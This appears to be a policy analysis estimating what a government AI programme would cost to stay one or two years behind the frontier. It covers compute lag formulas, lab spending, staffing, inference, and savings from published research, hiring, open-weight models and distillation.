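If computing per dollar improves by 40% a year (h = 1.4), a one-year lag with a one-year delay costs 30% as much as a frontier run, instead of 42%. Matsuoka expects an improvement of only 10% to 25% a year, because memory has become very expensive and now makes up so much of the cost of chips. At that rate, the run would cost 33% to 38% as much.

Followers don't always get the same chips at the same price, either. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own, and Pilz and colleagues think their internal teams probably pay less than outside customers and get access sooner. Export controls can raise a follower's costs far more. Scharre projected in 2024 that a developer limited to the older chips that American rules still allowed might face a roughly tenfold cost penalty by 2027. Those rules were aimed at China, but a middle power that depends on imported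 chips has reason to consider the same risk.

### The discount equals the gap in effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for how efficiently the methods in use at the time turn it into results. Each year a frontier lab spends f times as much on a run, each dollar buys h times as much computing, and each operation achieves a times as much. Its effective compute therefore grows by f × h × a, or f × d, each year. Over L years it grows by (f × d)^L, which is the same factor by which the follower's bill is smaller.

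So a model that costs 2% as much as a frontier run has 2% of a frontier model's effective compute. In this simple picture, a lag is equivalent to a small budget. A government that spent 2% of F on a run today, using the best current methods, would get a model about two years behind whether or not it planned to lag.

This weakens the usual argument for staying behind, because a low price is no advantage if the model is worth proportionally less. The argument works only if usefulness falls more slowly than effective compute, so that a model with 2% of a frontier model's effective compute is worth much more than 2% as much to its users.

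This plausibly often holds, because each further increase in compute tends to bring a smaller improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, roughly illustrates this. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, while effective compute has been multiplying. Each year of lag lowers a follower's score by about 14 points and divides its bill by 7 or more. If usefulness tracks the index, the second year of lag loses as much usefulness as the first but saves far less money. However, nobody knows how much less useful a model scoring 14 points lower would be to a hospital or a tax office.

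A lag matters little for some tasks and a lot for others. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a small budget now loses almost nothing by being behind. Pilz and colleagues, who discuss both kinds of case, call this a performance ceiling. Other abilities, like three-digit addition in early language models, appear rather suddenly as models grow, and a model just below such a threshold may be nearly useless for the task. In a lawsuit, a slight advantage over the opponent can bring most of the reward, so usefulness can also fall much faster than effective compute.

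### Why a fixed budget falls further behind

Training can get much cheaper without followers catching up. Pilz and colleagues explain this by separating two effects of the same progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance, which helps the leaders as well.

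The paper illustrates this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each spending a constant amount. After the first improvement in efficiency, only the large investor can build a model with some new capability. The company can do it after the second improvement and the individual after the third. All three have gained by then, but they are still in the same order, and the large investor has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can afford.

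In that example the lags stay constant because everyone's spending does. Pilz and colleagues add the complication that real frontier labs keep spending more, and the lag formula expresses this growth as f. To stay exactly one year behind, a follower has to keep paying 14% of F as F grows. The $210 million run is followed by a $500 million run a year later and a $1.2 billion run the year after that. Cheaper training doesn't prevent this increase, because the follower needs all of the efficiency gains to reach the next, harder target.

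Now suppose the budget for the final run stays fixed at B. The lag it can afford satisfies (f × d)^L = F / B. When F rises by a factor of f, L has to rise to compensate:

extra lag each year = log f / log (f × d)

With f at 2.4 and d at 3, the programme's lag grows by 0.44 of a year, or about five months, every year. A programme that starts one year behind would be a little over three years behind after five years. Faster catch-up slows this growth to about four months a year if d is 5, and three months if d is 10. With f at 3.5 and d at 3, the lag grows by more than six months a year.

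A constant knowledge delay adds a one-off penalty without changing this rate. At these values, each year of delay puts a programme with a fixed budget nearly seven months further behind.

Even a generous finance ministry would find it hard to stop the lag from growing. If the programme's budget grows by 50% a year, it still falls about three months further behind each year. The lag stays constant only if the budget grows as fast as the labs' budgets.

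The fixed-budget model still improves. At a d of 3, its effective compute triples every year and it advances a little over half as fast as the frontier, which could satisfy a government that only wants an adequate model. But the cost of staying a year behind the frontier will outgrow almost any ordinary public budget unless the labs' spending slows. It might well slow, because another five years of growth at 2.4-fold a year would take the cost of a single training run to about $120 billion.

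The access effect creates a different problem for a public programme, because it makes training cheaper for everyone else too. If it costs $29 million to train a model that matches the frontier of two years ago, many companies can afford it, and one of them may already have released such a model for free. The government would then need a reason other than price to train its own.

### Where the formula is too simple

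F covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI estimates that such runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. F also includes the cost of chips only for the time the developer uses them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's run cost $40 million on that basis, but the hardware would have cost about $800 million to buy. A government that rents chips or already has a suitable supercomputer can budget on the basis of the first figure, but one that has to build a cluster must find something like the second before training starts, and then put the chips to good use for years afterwards.

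The formula's smooth growth hides some large jumps. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found new ways to use post-training to teach models to reason, which could cut the pre-training needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. For a while, the frontier advanced while the cost of a training run fell. A follower that had planned to copy GPT-4.5 with the old methods would have budgeted far more than it needed, unless it couldn't learn the new ones.

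The formula is least reliable for long lags. At a d of 10, it gives a cost of about $110,000 for matching the frontier of three years ago, which seems too low for a model with the same breadth of knowledge. Small training runs gain less than large ones from some improvements, so d probably falls as the budget shrinks. The figures for lags of one or two years at a d of 3 to 5 are more reliable than those in the bottom right-hand corner of the table.

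Finally, f and d are linked, and both can change over time. The labs spend part of their money on finding methods that later make training cheaper for followers. If they cut their spending, a follower's bill would grow more slowly, but after a while its costs for a given capability might also fall more slowly. If AI systems took over much of the research, both rates could change within the lifetime of a single public programme.

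## The full bill for a public programme, at the frontier and behind it

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its model DeepSeek-V3 had cost just under $5.6 million, a figure people still cite as evidence that advanced AI is cheap to build. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers the pre-training and post-training of one model. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, the company's earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data.

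Leicht calls such figures "wildly misleading", even if a final training run in 2025 did cost only a few million dollars. A developer also needs compute for experiments and for the AI coding agents that now do much of its work, and training has become much more expensive since 2025.

### From one training run to a year of research

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the final training runs of three developers with everything each one spent on R&D compute over about a year:

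| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Zhipu AI | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The OpenAI figures are estimates for 2024. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the number of operations in each final training run and convert it into dollars. They assumed that chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and ran at 15–35% of their peak speed during pre-training.

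These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Zhipu AI's share may be slightly too high because its filing doesn't separately report research done on the chips it owns.

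If followers can copy what works, they should need fewer experiments, and final training runs should take up more of their compute. MiniMax fits that prediction, though it may also have had help, since Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Zhipu AI doesn't fit, because the share of its compute that goes to final training runs is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds.

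The share is also an awkward measure of what copying saves. A follower that learns a method from the frontier labs may spend the savings on other experiments, so its share stays low even though it got further on the same budget. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final training runs, compared with about $190 million for Zhipu AI and $110 million for MiniMax. These figures suggest that the cost of experiments falls roughly in proportion to the size of the final runs they prepare for. They don't show that copying saves money, because the two Chinese companies were training less capable models.

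A follower should therefore budget three to seven dollars for other R&D compute for every dollar it spends on final runs. By that rule, DeepSeek's $5.6 million run would imply research costs of roughly $25–45 million, before salaries.

That allowance already includes some failures, because R&D compute covers crashed jobs, idle chips and models that the developer never releases. But an average offers little protection to a programme that plans only one big run a year. If that run fails in its last month, the programme has to pay for most of it again or explain to a parliament why it has no model.

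### What it would cost to match the frontier

Leicht's plan for a group of middle powers to match the frontier costs about $500 billion over four years. He splits it up roughly as follows:

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres to house them | $275–300 billion |
| Political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
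| Renting compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power plants | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

For the compute figure, Leicht assumes that the project needs about as much compute as one major American lab had scheduled when he was writing, in June 2026. He expects the project to use less compute than a lab for inference and perhaps more for research, since it would have few customers at first. He also expects it to pay more per chip than the big cloud companies, because it would be new to building data centres and would be buying in a tight market.

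The cost of political support consists of subsidised electricity for industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and direct payments to people who lose out from AI. Leicht calls these measures "effectively a package of bribes". Private labs don't have this expense, but he thinks a public project that takes years to produce a frontier model would not survive several elections without such measures.

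The staff budget is higher than its own assumptions imply. It includes $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers earning $5–8 million a year, but 150 people at $8 million each would cost less than $5 billion over four years. Leicht presents these sums as order-of-magnitude estimates, and an error of $5 billion is small compared with the cost of the chips.

Leicht expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the project's cost, according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him. A programme that starts late and still aims for the frontier has to catch up with a more expensive target. This is consistent with the lag argument, in which a programme saves money by choosing an older target.

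*CERN for AI*, written by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposes a European institute at a much lower cost of €30–35 billion over three years. Its detailed estimate is €31.5 billion, of which €13 billion is for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips. Connecting the chips costs €5 billion, buildings and cooling €6.5 billion, staff €4.5 billion, energy €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion.

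Most of the difference comes from the number of chips. Juijn and colleagues wanted infrastructure that would be competitive by 2026, and 400,000 chips looked like enough when OpenAI and xAI were each planning sites with 100,000 superchips. Leicht wants 3 million. He also budgets $92,000–100,000 per chip, including the data centre, whereas Juijn and colleagues budget about €61,000.

The two projects also have different aims. Juijn and colleagues advise Europe against trying to beat American companies with current methods, and would instead fund several neglected approaches to making AI trustworthy. They say the institute can rent out its chips if the research fails. That makes their proposal less risky than Leicht's, but €31.5 billion is not an estimate of the cost of matching the best model.

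In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much computing the United States could buy with a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American economic output, equivalent to about $122 billion a year now. NASA took 0.8% at the height of Apollo, or about $244 billion. Epoch AI assumed that four-fifths of the money would go on hardware and that a dollar would buy 30% more computing each year. Three years of Apollo-scale spending would then pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Three years at the Manhattan scale would pay for half as many.

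An Apollo-scale budget is close to what the industry was already going to spend. Epoch AI projected that US spending on AI hardware would average about $230 billion a year, so a national project could get a similar result by pooling chips that companies were already buying. Epoch estimated that pooling would give the project the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2027. They would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants with that capacity might cost only about $8 billion, though building them quickly would cost more.

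Those figures are for the largest possible run, with every chip working on it for 100 days. That would leave no chips free for experiments, and the figures don't include the effect of such a large buyer on chip prices. Epoch AI also warns that a developer can't scale up a thousandfold in one step, because it needs time for trial runs at intermediate sizes.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. He expects each generation of frontier models to cost about ten times as much as the last. For GPT-6's generation, he predicts $1–10 billion for a training run and $10–100 billion for the cluster of chips it runs on. At that rate, the next generation would need a cluster costing at least $100 billion. The estimate of $1.5 billion for a frontier run at the end of 2026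 falls within his range for a GPT-6-generation training run.

Belfield bases his proposed partnership on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost in return for access. He puts the aircraft's initial cost at $400 billion and considers that comparable to building and operating a cluster for a run of 10²⁹ operations. Sharing the cost would spread the borrowing over several governments, and private investors could provide part of the money. Governments also buy slowly, so he suggests that the partnership order the next generation of chips in advance instead of competing for the current one. He admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

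### What the labs are spending

OpenAI's audited accounts, as reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), show that it spent $34 billion in 2025, up from $12.5 billion in 2024. Research and development took $19.2 billion of the 2025 total, including $10.6 billion in payments to Microsoft that were probably mostly for compute. OpenAI's research spending reached $8.6 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to a Chinese-language article by Long Yue (2026). Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

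Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year, nearly four times OpenAI's 2025 spending. Much of the gap exists because the project would buy its chips up front, while the labs have mostly rented theirs from cloud companies and paid over time.

The labs' contracts for future years make a better comparison. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's agreements with Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and others at $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts roughly $800 billion. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had promised cloud companies about $665 billion through 2030, according to Long. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

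Leicht's compute budget, which he set to match one lab's plans, is now about half of what either lab has committed to. The labs' contracts also cover inference for millions of customers, and some may run longer than four years, so a public project wouldn't have to match them in full. Even so, $500 billion now looks like a low estimate for reaching the frontier and staying there. The €31.5 billion proposal comes to €10.5 billion a year, whereas Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

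### Staff, data and security

Juijn and colleagues plan for about 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 each, or €1.5 billion a year. Leicht plans for about the same number but expects them to cost $16 billion a year, roughly ten times as much. He wants to hire from the frontier labs, whose staff would give up shares that may soon be very valuable, and a public project would have to replace those shares with cash. OpenAI's share-based pay cost the company more than $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

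A programme behind the frontier needs fewer people, and fewer exceptional ones, because it doesn't have to invent the next method. But an engineer could earn just as much at OpenAI however far behind the government plans to be. A planned lag might even make hiring harder, because reproducing last year's model isn't much of a challenge, and Leicht thinks researchers want an interesting challenge and a mission they believe in as well as money.

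Staff also need AI agents to work with. Leicht budgets $3 billion over the first 18 months for access to foreign coding agents, and worries that the labs could refuse to sell to a competitor. A programme that stays behind never gets a frontier agent of its own, so it would have to keep paying for access or accept slower work.

Neither budget has a separate line for data. A developer pays for the right to use books and news archives, for experts who write and check examples, and for training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic checks. One such task might be a copy of a software project with a bug and a set of tests that pass only once the model has fixed it. Some of this gets cheaper for a programme that lags the frontier, because others publish similar material or newer models can generate it. Data in a country's own languages, or from its courts and clinics, doesn't get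 cheaper with time, because nobody else is likely to collect it.

Security has no published price either, but Belfield describes what it involves. The research institute RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights, and in 2024 no AI company reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Keeping out a hostile state takes the fourth or fifth level. Staff might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, answer questions about their finances and private lives, and ask permission to attend a conference abroad. Belfield expects this to slow research and put people off joining, so part of the cost of security would be higher pay.

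Lagging behind the frontier reduces the security burden more than most others. Few spies would take risks to steal a model when an equally good one is free to download, and a programme that publishes its weights has none to keep secret. It still has to protect users' data and prevent tampering with the model.

A programme that needs fewer chips also spends less on data centres and power. Juijn and colleagues put buildings, cooling and electrical equipment at €14 million per megawatt, which is half the price of the chips. A programme that rents chips pays for all this through the hourly rate. Renting at short notice can still be expensive, and Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for one of xAI's clusters.

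### Inference grows with use

OpenAI's cost of revenue, mostly the cost of running its models for customers, rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025. For a company, extra use usually brings extra income. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. A government that offers its model free to schools and hospitals pays for their use without earning any income from it.

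A lag cuts the cost of training much more than the cost of each answer. Developers tend to increase parameters and training tokens at about the same rate, so parameters grow only with the square root of training compute. With f at 2.4 and d at 3, a follower one year behind uses 1/7.2 of the compute in a frontier run. Its model has about 1/√7.2, or 1/2.7, as many parameters, and each answer costs about 1/2.7 as much because that cost depends mainly on the number of parameters. With a two-year lag, training costs 1/52 as much and an answer 1/7.2 as much.

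This is only a rough rule, because a developer can shift costs between training and inference, and a weaker model may generate more tokens before reaching a correct answer.

Lagging behind the frontier doesn't reduce the number of answers a programme has to provide, unless its model is so poor that people stop using it. Suppose 10 million people each ask 20 questions a day on 250 days a year, which makes 50 billion answers. At 0.04 cents each, the lowest price that Roodman and Bye found for a difficult science question, they cost $20 million a year. At one cent each, they cost $500 million. If people instead give whole tasks to an agent that works for several minutes, ten cents each is a modest estimate, and the total is $5 billion.

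A programme can avoid this cost by publishing the weights and leaving others to run the model. The country still pays, but through the budgets of hospitals, universities and companies. Some of them won't have the chips or staff to run the model.

### A budget for a programme one year behind

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a public programme rents its chips and trains one main model a year. A frontier training run costs $1.5 billion. If the programme stays one year behind the frontier, its final training run costs $210 million by the lag formula. It also spends $5 on other R&D compute for every dollar it spends on the final run, a ratio between MiniMax's and Zhipu AI's.

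It employs 1,000 people at $600,000 a year, which is close to the rate in *CERN for AI*, and 50 senior researchers at $5 million, the bottom of Leicht's range. The figures for data and for security, testing and administration are guesses, because developers don't publish those costs. The programme serves 50 billion answers a year at one cent each. The table also shows the same programme level with the frontier and two years behind it, in millions of dollars:

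| Yearly cost | Level with the frontier | One year behind | Two years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 1,500 | 210 | 30 |
| Experiments, generated data and failed runs | 7,500 | 1,050 | 150 |
| Staff | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Bought data and training environments | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Security, testing and administration | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inference | 1,350 | 500 | 190 |
| Total | 11,500 | 2,910 | 1,520 |
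| Share of the cost at the frontier | 100% | 25% | 13% |

A programme one year behind the frontier spends 14% as much on its final run as a programme at the frontier, and 25% as much overall. With a two-year lag, those figures fall to 2% and 13%. At that point, staff costs make up more than half of the budget and the final run makes up 2%. Falling further behind would save little more.

The first column is a minimum. It has the same staff as the others to isolate the effect of the lag, but a programme that tried to match the frontier would need more people and pay them more. With OpenAI's ratio of final runs to R&D compute, the first column would also rise by $6.6 billion. The true discount for being one year behind is therefore probably larger than the table shows. The two-year column is more likely to be too low, because $150 million of experiments probably would not keep 1,050 people usefully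 busy.

Pay affects the one-year budget more than the catch-up rate, d, does. If d is 5 instead of 3, the total falls from $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion. If the 1,000 ordinary staff cost as much as Leicht expects, about $3.3 million a year each, the total rises to $5.6 billion. Foreign coding agents, which the table leaves out, would add nearly $700 million at his rate per employee. The price of an answer affects the budget even more. If each answer costs ten cents instead of one, the total rises to $7.4 billion.

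The table also leaves out the large upfront cost of buying chips, because it assumes the programme rents them. At $2 an hour per chip, the programme's spending on research and inference would rent about 100,000 H100 chips all year. The newer chips in the *CERN for AI* budget each do a little more than twice as much work, so the programme would need roughly 45,000 of them. At €61,000 each, including buildings, they would cost about €2.7 billion up front. A country worried about losing access to foreign AI may still prefer to own its chips, because a foreign cloud company can cut off a customer.

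The bill also grows each year if the programme is to stay only one year behind the frontier. Spending on R&D compute, including the final run, has to rise 2.4-fold each year, from $1.3 billion to $3 billion and then $7.3 billion. Even if staff and use stay the same, the programme costs $4.7 billion in its second year and $8.9 billion in its third. The three years cost about $16.5 billion in total, roughly half of what Juijn and colleagues propose to spend over the same period.

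The European Future AI Lab's initial funding of €1 billion would pay for about the first five months.

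## What a follower can copy: published research, people and other models' outputs

A programme one year behind the frontier would spend about $1 billion a year on experiments, generated data and failed runs, more than on anything else. The frontier labs have already run many of those experiments. A follower can avoid repeating some of them by reading published research, hiring people who took part, starting from a model that another developer has released, or training on a stronger model's answers.

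### Published research

In late 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Within seven months, according to Epoch AI, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew a few features of AlphaFold 2's design, such as its use of a single network to turn related protein sequences into a finished structure, but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details only on the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

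RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard competition test, and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. RoseTTAFold took roughly half as much compute to train, so a bigger budget might have closed some of the gap. The academics' main advantage was that they already knew the general approach worked, which matters a lot in a field where researchers use much of their compute on ideas that fail.

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several labs had their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that followers had some warning. OpenAI's paper on rewarding models for good reasoning and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown both suggested what it was building. By mid-2024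 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper DeepSeek then published on how it built R1, gives the training recipe and describes what went wrong. The researchers tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was right. They tried a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but text offers far more possible moves than a board game. Reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters gave no meaningful improvement in competition mathematics, and only larger models benefited. Researchers on another programme can use these results to avoid some expensive failures.

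In *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published the training data, code, logs and intermediate versions of a model with 32 billion parameters, so a government could repeat the whole process. Training took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

A programme that relied on published research would end up with a small model. Methods that work at 32 billion parameters can fail in much larger training runs, and the labs that do the largest runs publish the least about them. Published research therefore saves a programme the most when it aims to build a small model.

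### Hiring

Some of the most valuable knowledge can be stated very briefly. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the secrets behind a model's design and training often come down to a few sentences, perhaps only one, and that researchers frequently carry them in their heads from one employer to the next.

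Taking an employer's confidential documents can be a crime. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage for taking large amounts of confidential information from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. A public programme would want its recruits to bring their judgement but no files from their former employers. Even then, confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say.

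A lab can also restrict what each employee knows. If the team that prepares the data doesn't know how the reinforcement learning team builds its tasks, a person who leaves takes only part of the recipe, and a follower has to hire from several teams to reconstruct it. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the labs do this. Labs have a reason not to overdo it, because researchers make slower progress when they can't talk to one another. And because researchers gossip, these restrictions work badly for a secret that can be stated in one sentence.

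Hiring is probably worth its high price. With f at 2.4, d at 3 and chips improving 1.4-fold a year, a programme that is one year behind and learns the labs' methods a year late pays about $446 million for its final training run. If well-chosen recruits cut the delay in learning methods to six months, the run costs $305 million. With five dollars of other R&D compute for every dollar of the final run, the total saving is about $850 million a year, compared with $250 million for the 50 senior researchers in the budget. Nobody has measured how much such people shorten the delay, but the saving would cover their cost even if they shortened it by only two months.

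A follower has to compete with the frontier labs for researchers. Epoch AI reports that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Some researchers leave rich labs for poorer ones, as when OpenAI staff moved to the French company Mistral. But many more move from universities into industry, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

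### Starting from someone else's model

A programme can skip pre-training by downloading an open-weight model and doing only the post-training. This is already common. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

Pre-training and the related stages took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train Olmo 3. If they made up the same share of the final run and experiments in a programme one year behind the frontier, the programme would save about $1 billion of its $2.9 billion budget by starting from an existing model. The actual saving is probably smaller, because the newest models need much more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 did.

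In return, the programme has to accept another developer's choices. It usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't be sure what the model has learned or whose copyright it might infringe. If the original developer used little text in the country's language, post-training can only partly make up for it.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) points out, in favour of open models, that nobody can take back weights a government has already downloaded. But a programme that wants to stay a year behind the frontier needs a better base model every year, and developers may stop providing them. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed. Meta argued for open models in 2024, then reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, before saying it would eventually release open versions. Some developers also publish only the finished model. Alibaba, for example, released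 Qwen 3 32B without the version from before post-training, which a programme would most like to have.

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, which creates a political problem. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House committee on China reported that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Both committees are hostile to China, but a European government that built its national model on Qwen would still have to address these concerns, and it would depend on Chinese companies instead of American ones.

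A fully open base such as Olmo 3 avoids most of this, at the price of a smaller and weaker model.

### How distillation works

Distillation lets a programme use a stronger model without having its weights. In its usual form it goes like this:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It also saves the step-by-step reasoning if the teacher reveals it.
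3. It throws out answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly written. A program can check many of them against known solutions.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token.

Distillation originally referred specifically to training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to every possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the chosen token alone. Commercial services don't reveal them, so an outsider can only train on the text.

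In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters reported the case after reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The model being copied can also clean up existing training data or grade the attempts of the model being trained (CNAS, *Adversarial Distillation*, 2026).

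The labs also distil their own models. Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) credits the method with "remarkably reduced costs and efforts". A public programme could likewise train one large model and distil it into small ones cheap enough to run for millions of people.

### What distillation gains

The clearest public results come from DeepSeek. It generated 800,000 examples with R1 and used them to train Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. These are their scores, in per cent, on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

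| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

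Even the smallest student model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, by 28.9% to 9.3%, though GPT-4o did much better in science and programming. Smaller students scored only slightly lower than larger ones on the easier mathematics test, but much lower on everything else.

From these results, Epoch AI estimated that distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed several-fold for GPQA and at least a hundredfold for MATH. Such a wide gap suggests that the student mostly acquires particular skills. Distillation could therefore save a government a lot of compute on a mathematics tutor, but probably much less on a model with broad knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

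DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on R1's written answers, which conflicts with Epoch AI's statement that the student models learned from R1's full probabilities. An outsider would find it hard to copy training that used the full probabilities, but anyone who can obtain a teacher model's reasoning as text could do much the same as the paper describes.

The amount of text needed is also small. The 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

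Olmo 3 is a better guide to the saving for a general model. Its developers used distillation among other methods, and trained it on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size. Ettinger and colleagues claim only that Olmo 3 narrowed the gap with the best open models of its size, and their scores support that claim better than Epoch AI's statement that it outperformed them. The improved Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen 3 by 78.1% to 70.9% in a 2025 mathematics competition and was far better at following precise instructions, but it lost by 57.5% to 67.3% on GPQA and by 83.3% to 90.2% in programming.

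So distillation could have contributed at most about a sixfold saving there, because better data selection and training methods also helped. That figure also excludes the cost of generating the data. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the team generated synthetic data using millions of chip-hours on Frontier, an American government supercomputer, and publicly funded cloud credits. The final run took about 1.4 million chip-hours, on different chips.

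### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, by training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. This model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one, and also scored lower on the other three tests. Across all four, the distilled model's average was 13 points higher. Mistral ran a similar comparison on a 24-billion-parameter model and found a difference of less than two points, according to *Scale or Reason?* (2025). Distillation seems worthwhile for small models, though more so in some cases than others.

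For the largest models, training on another model's outputs mostly provides a starting point. Reinforcement learning is the stage of post-training that strengthens whatever led a model to a correct answer. It is meant to correct that model's own mistakes, so it has to use the model's own attempts, and a follower can't buy those from OpenAI. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

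A teacher's answers help at the beginning, when a model solves too few problems to learn much from its own successes. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that followers could manage without this help. DeepSeek showed this was possible with R1-Zero, a version it trained before R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, although its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

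A researcher at Zyphra thinks the main bottleneck is building enough varied tasks, with checks that a model can't pass without solving them. American labs pay companies such as Scale and Mercor for experts' worked solutions, while Chinese labs get something similar from American models because that is cheaper and less trouble. A public programme without a stronger model to copy from could hire doctors, lawyers and engineers to write solutions. That would cost more, but it would also produce material on the country's own laws and institutions that no foreign model could supply.

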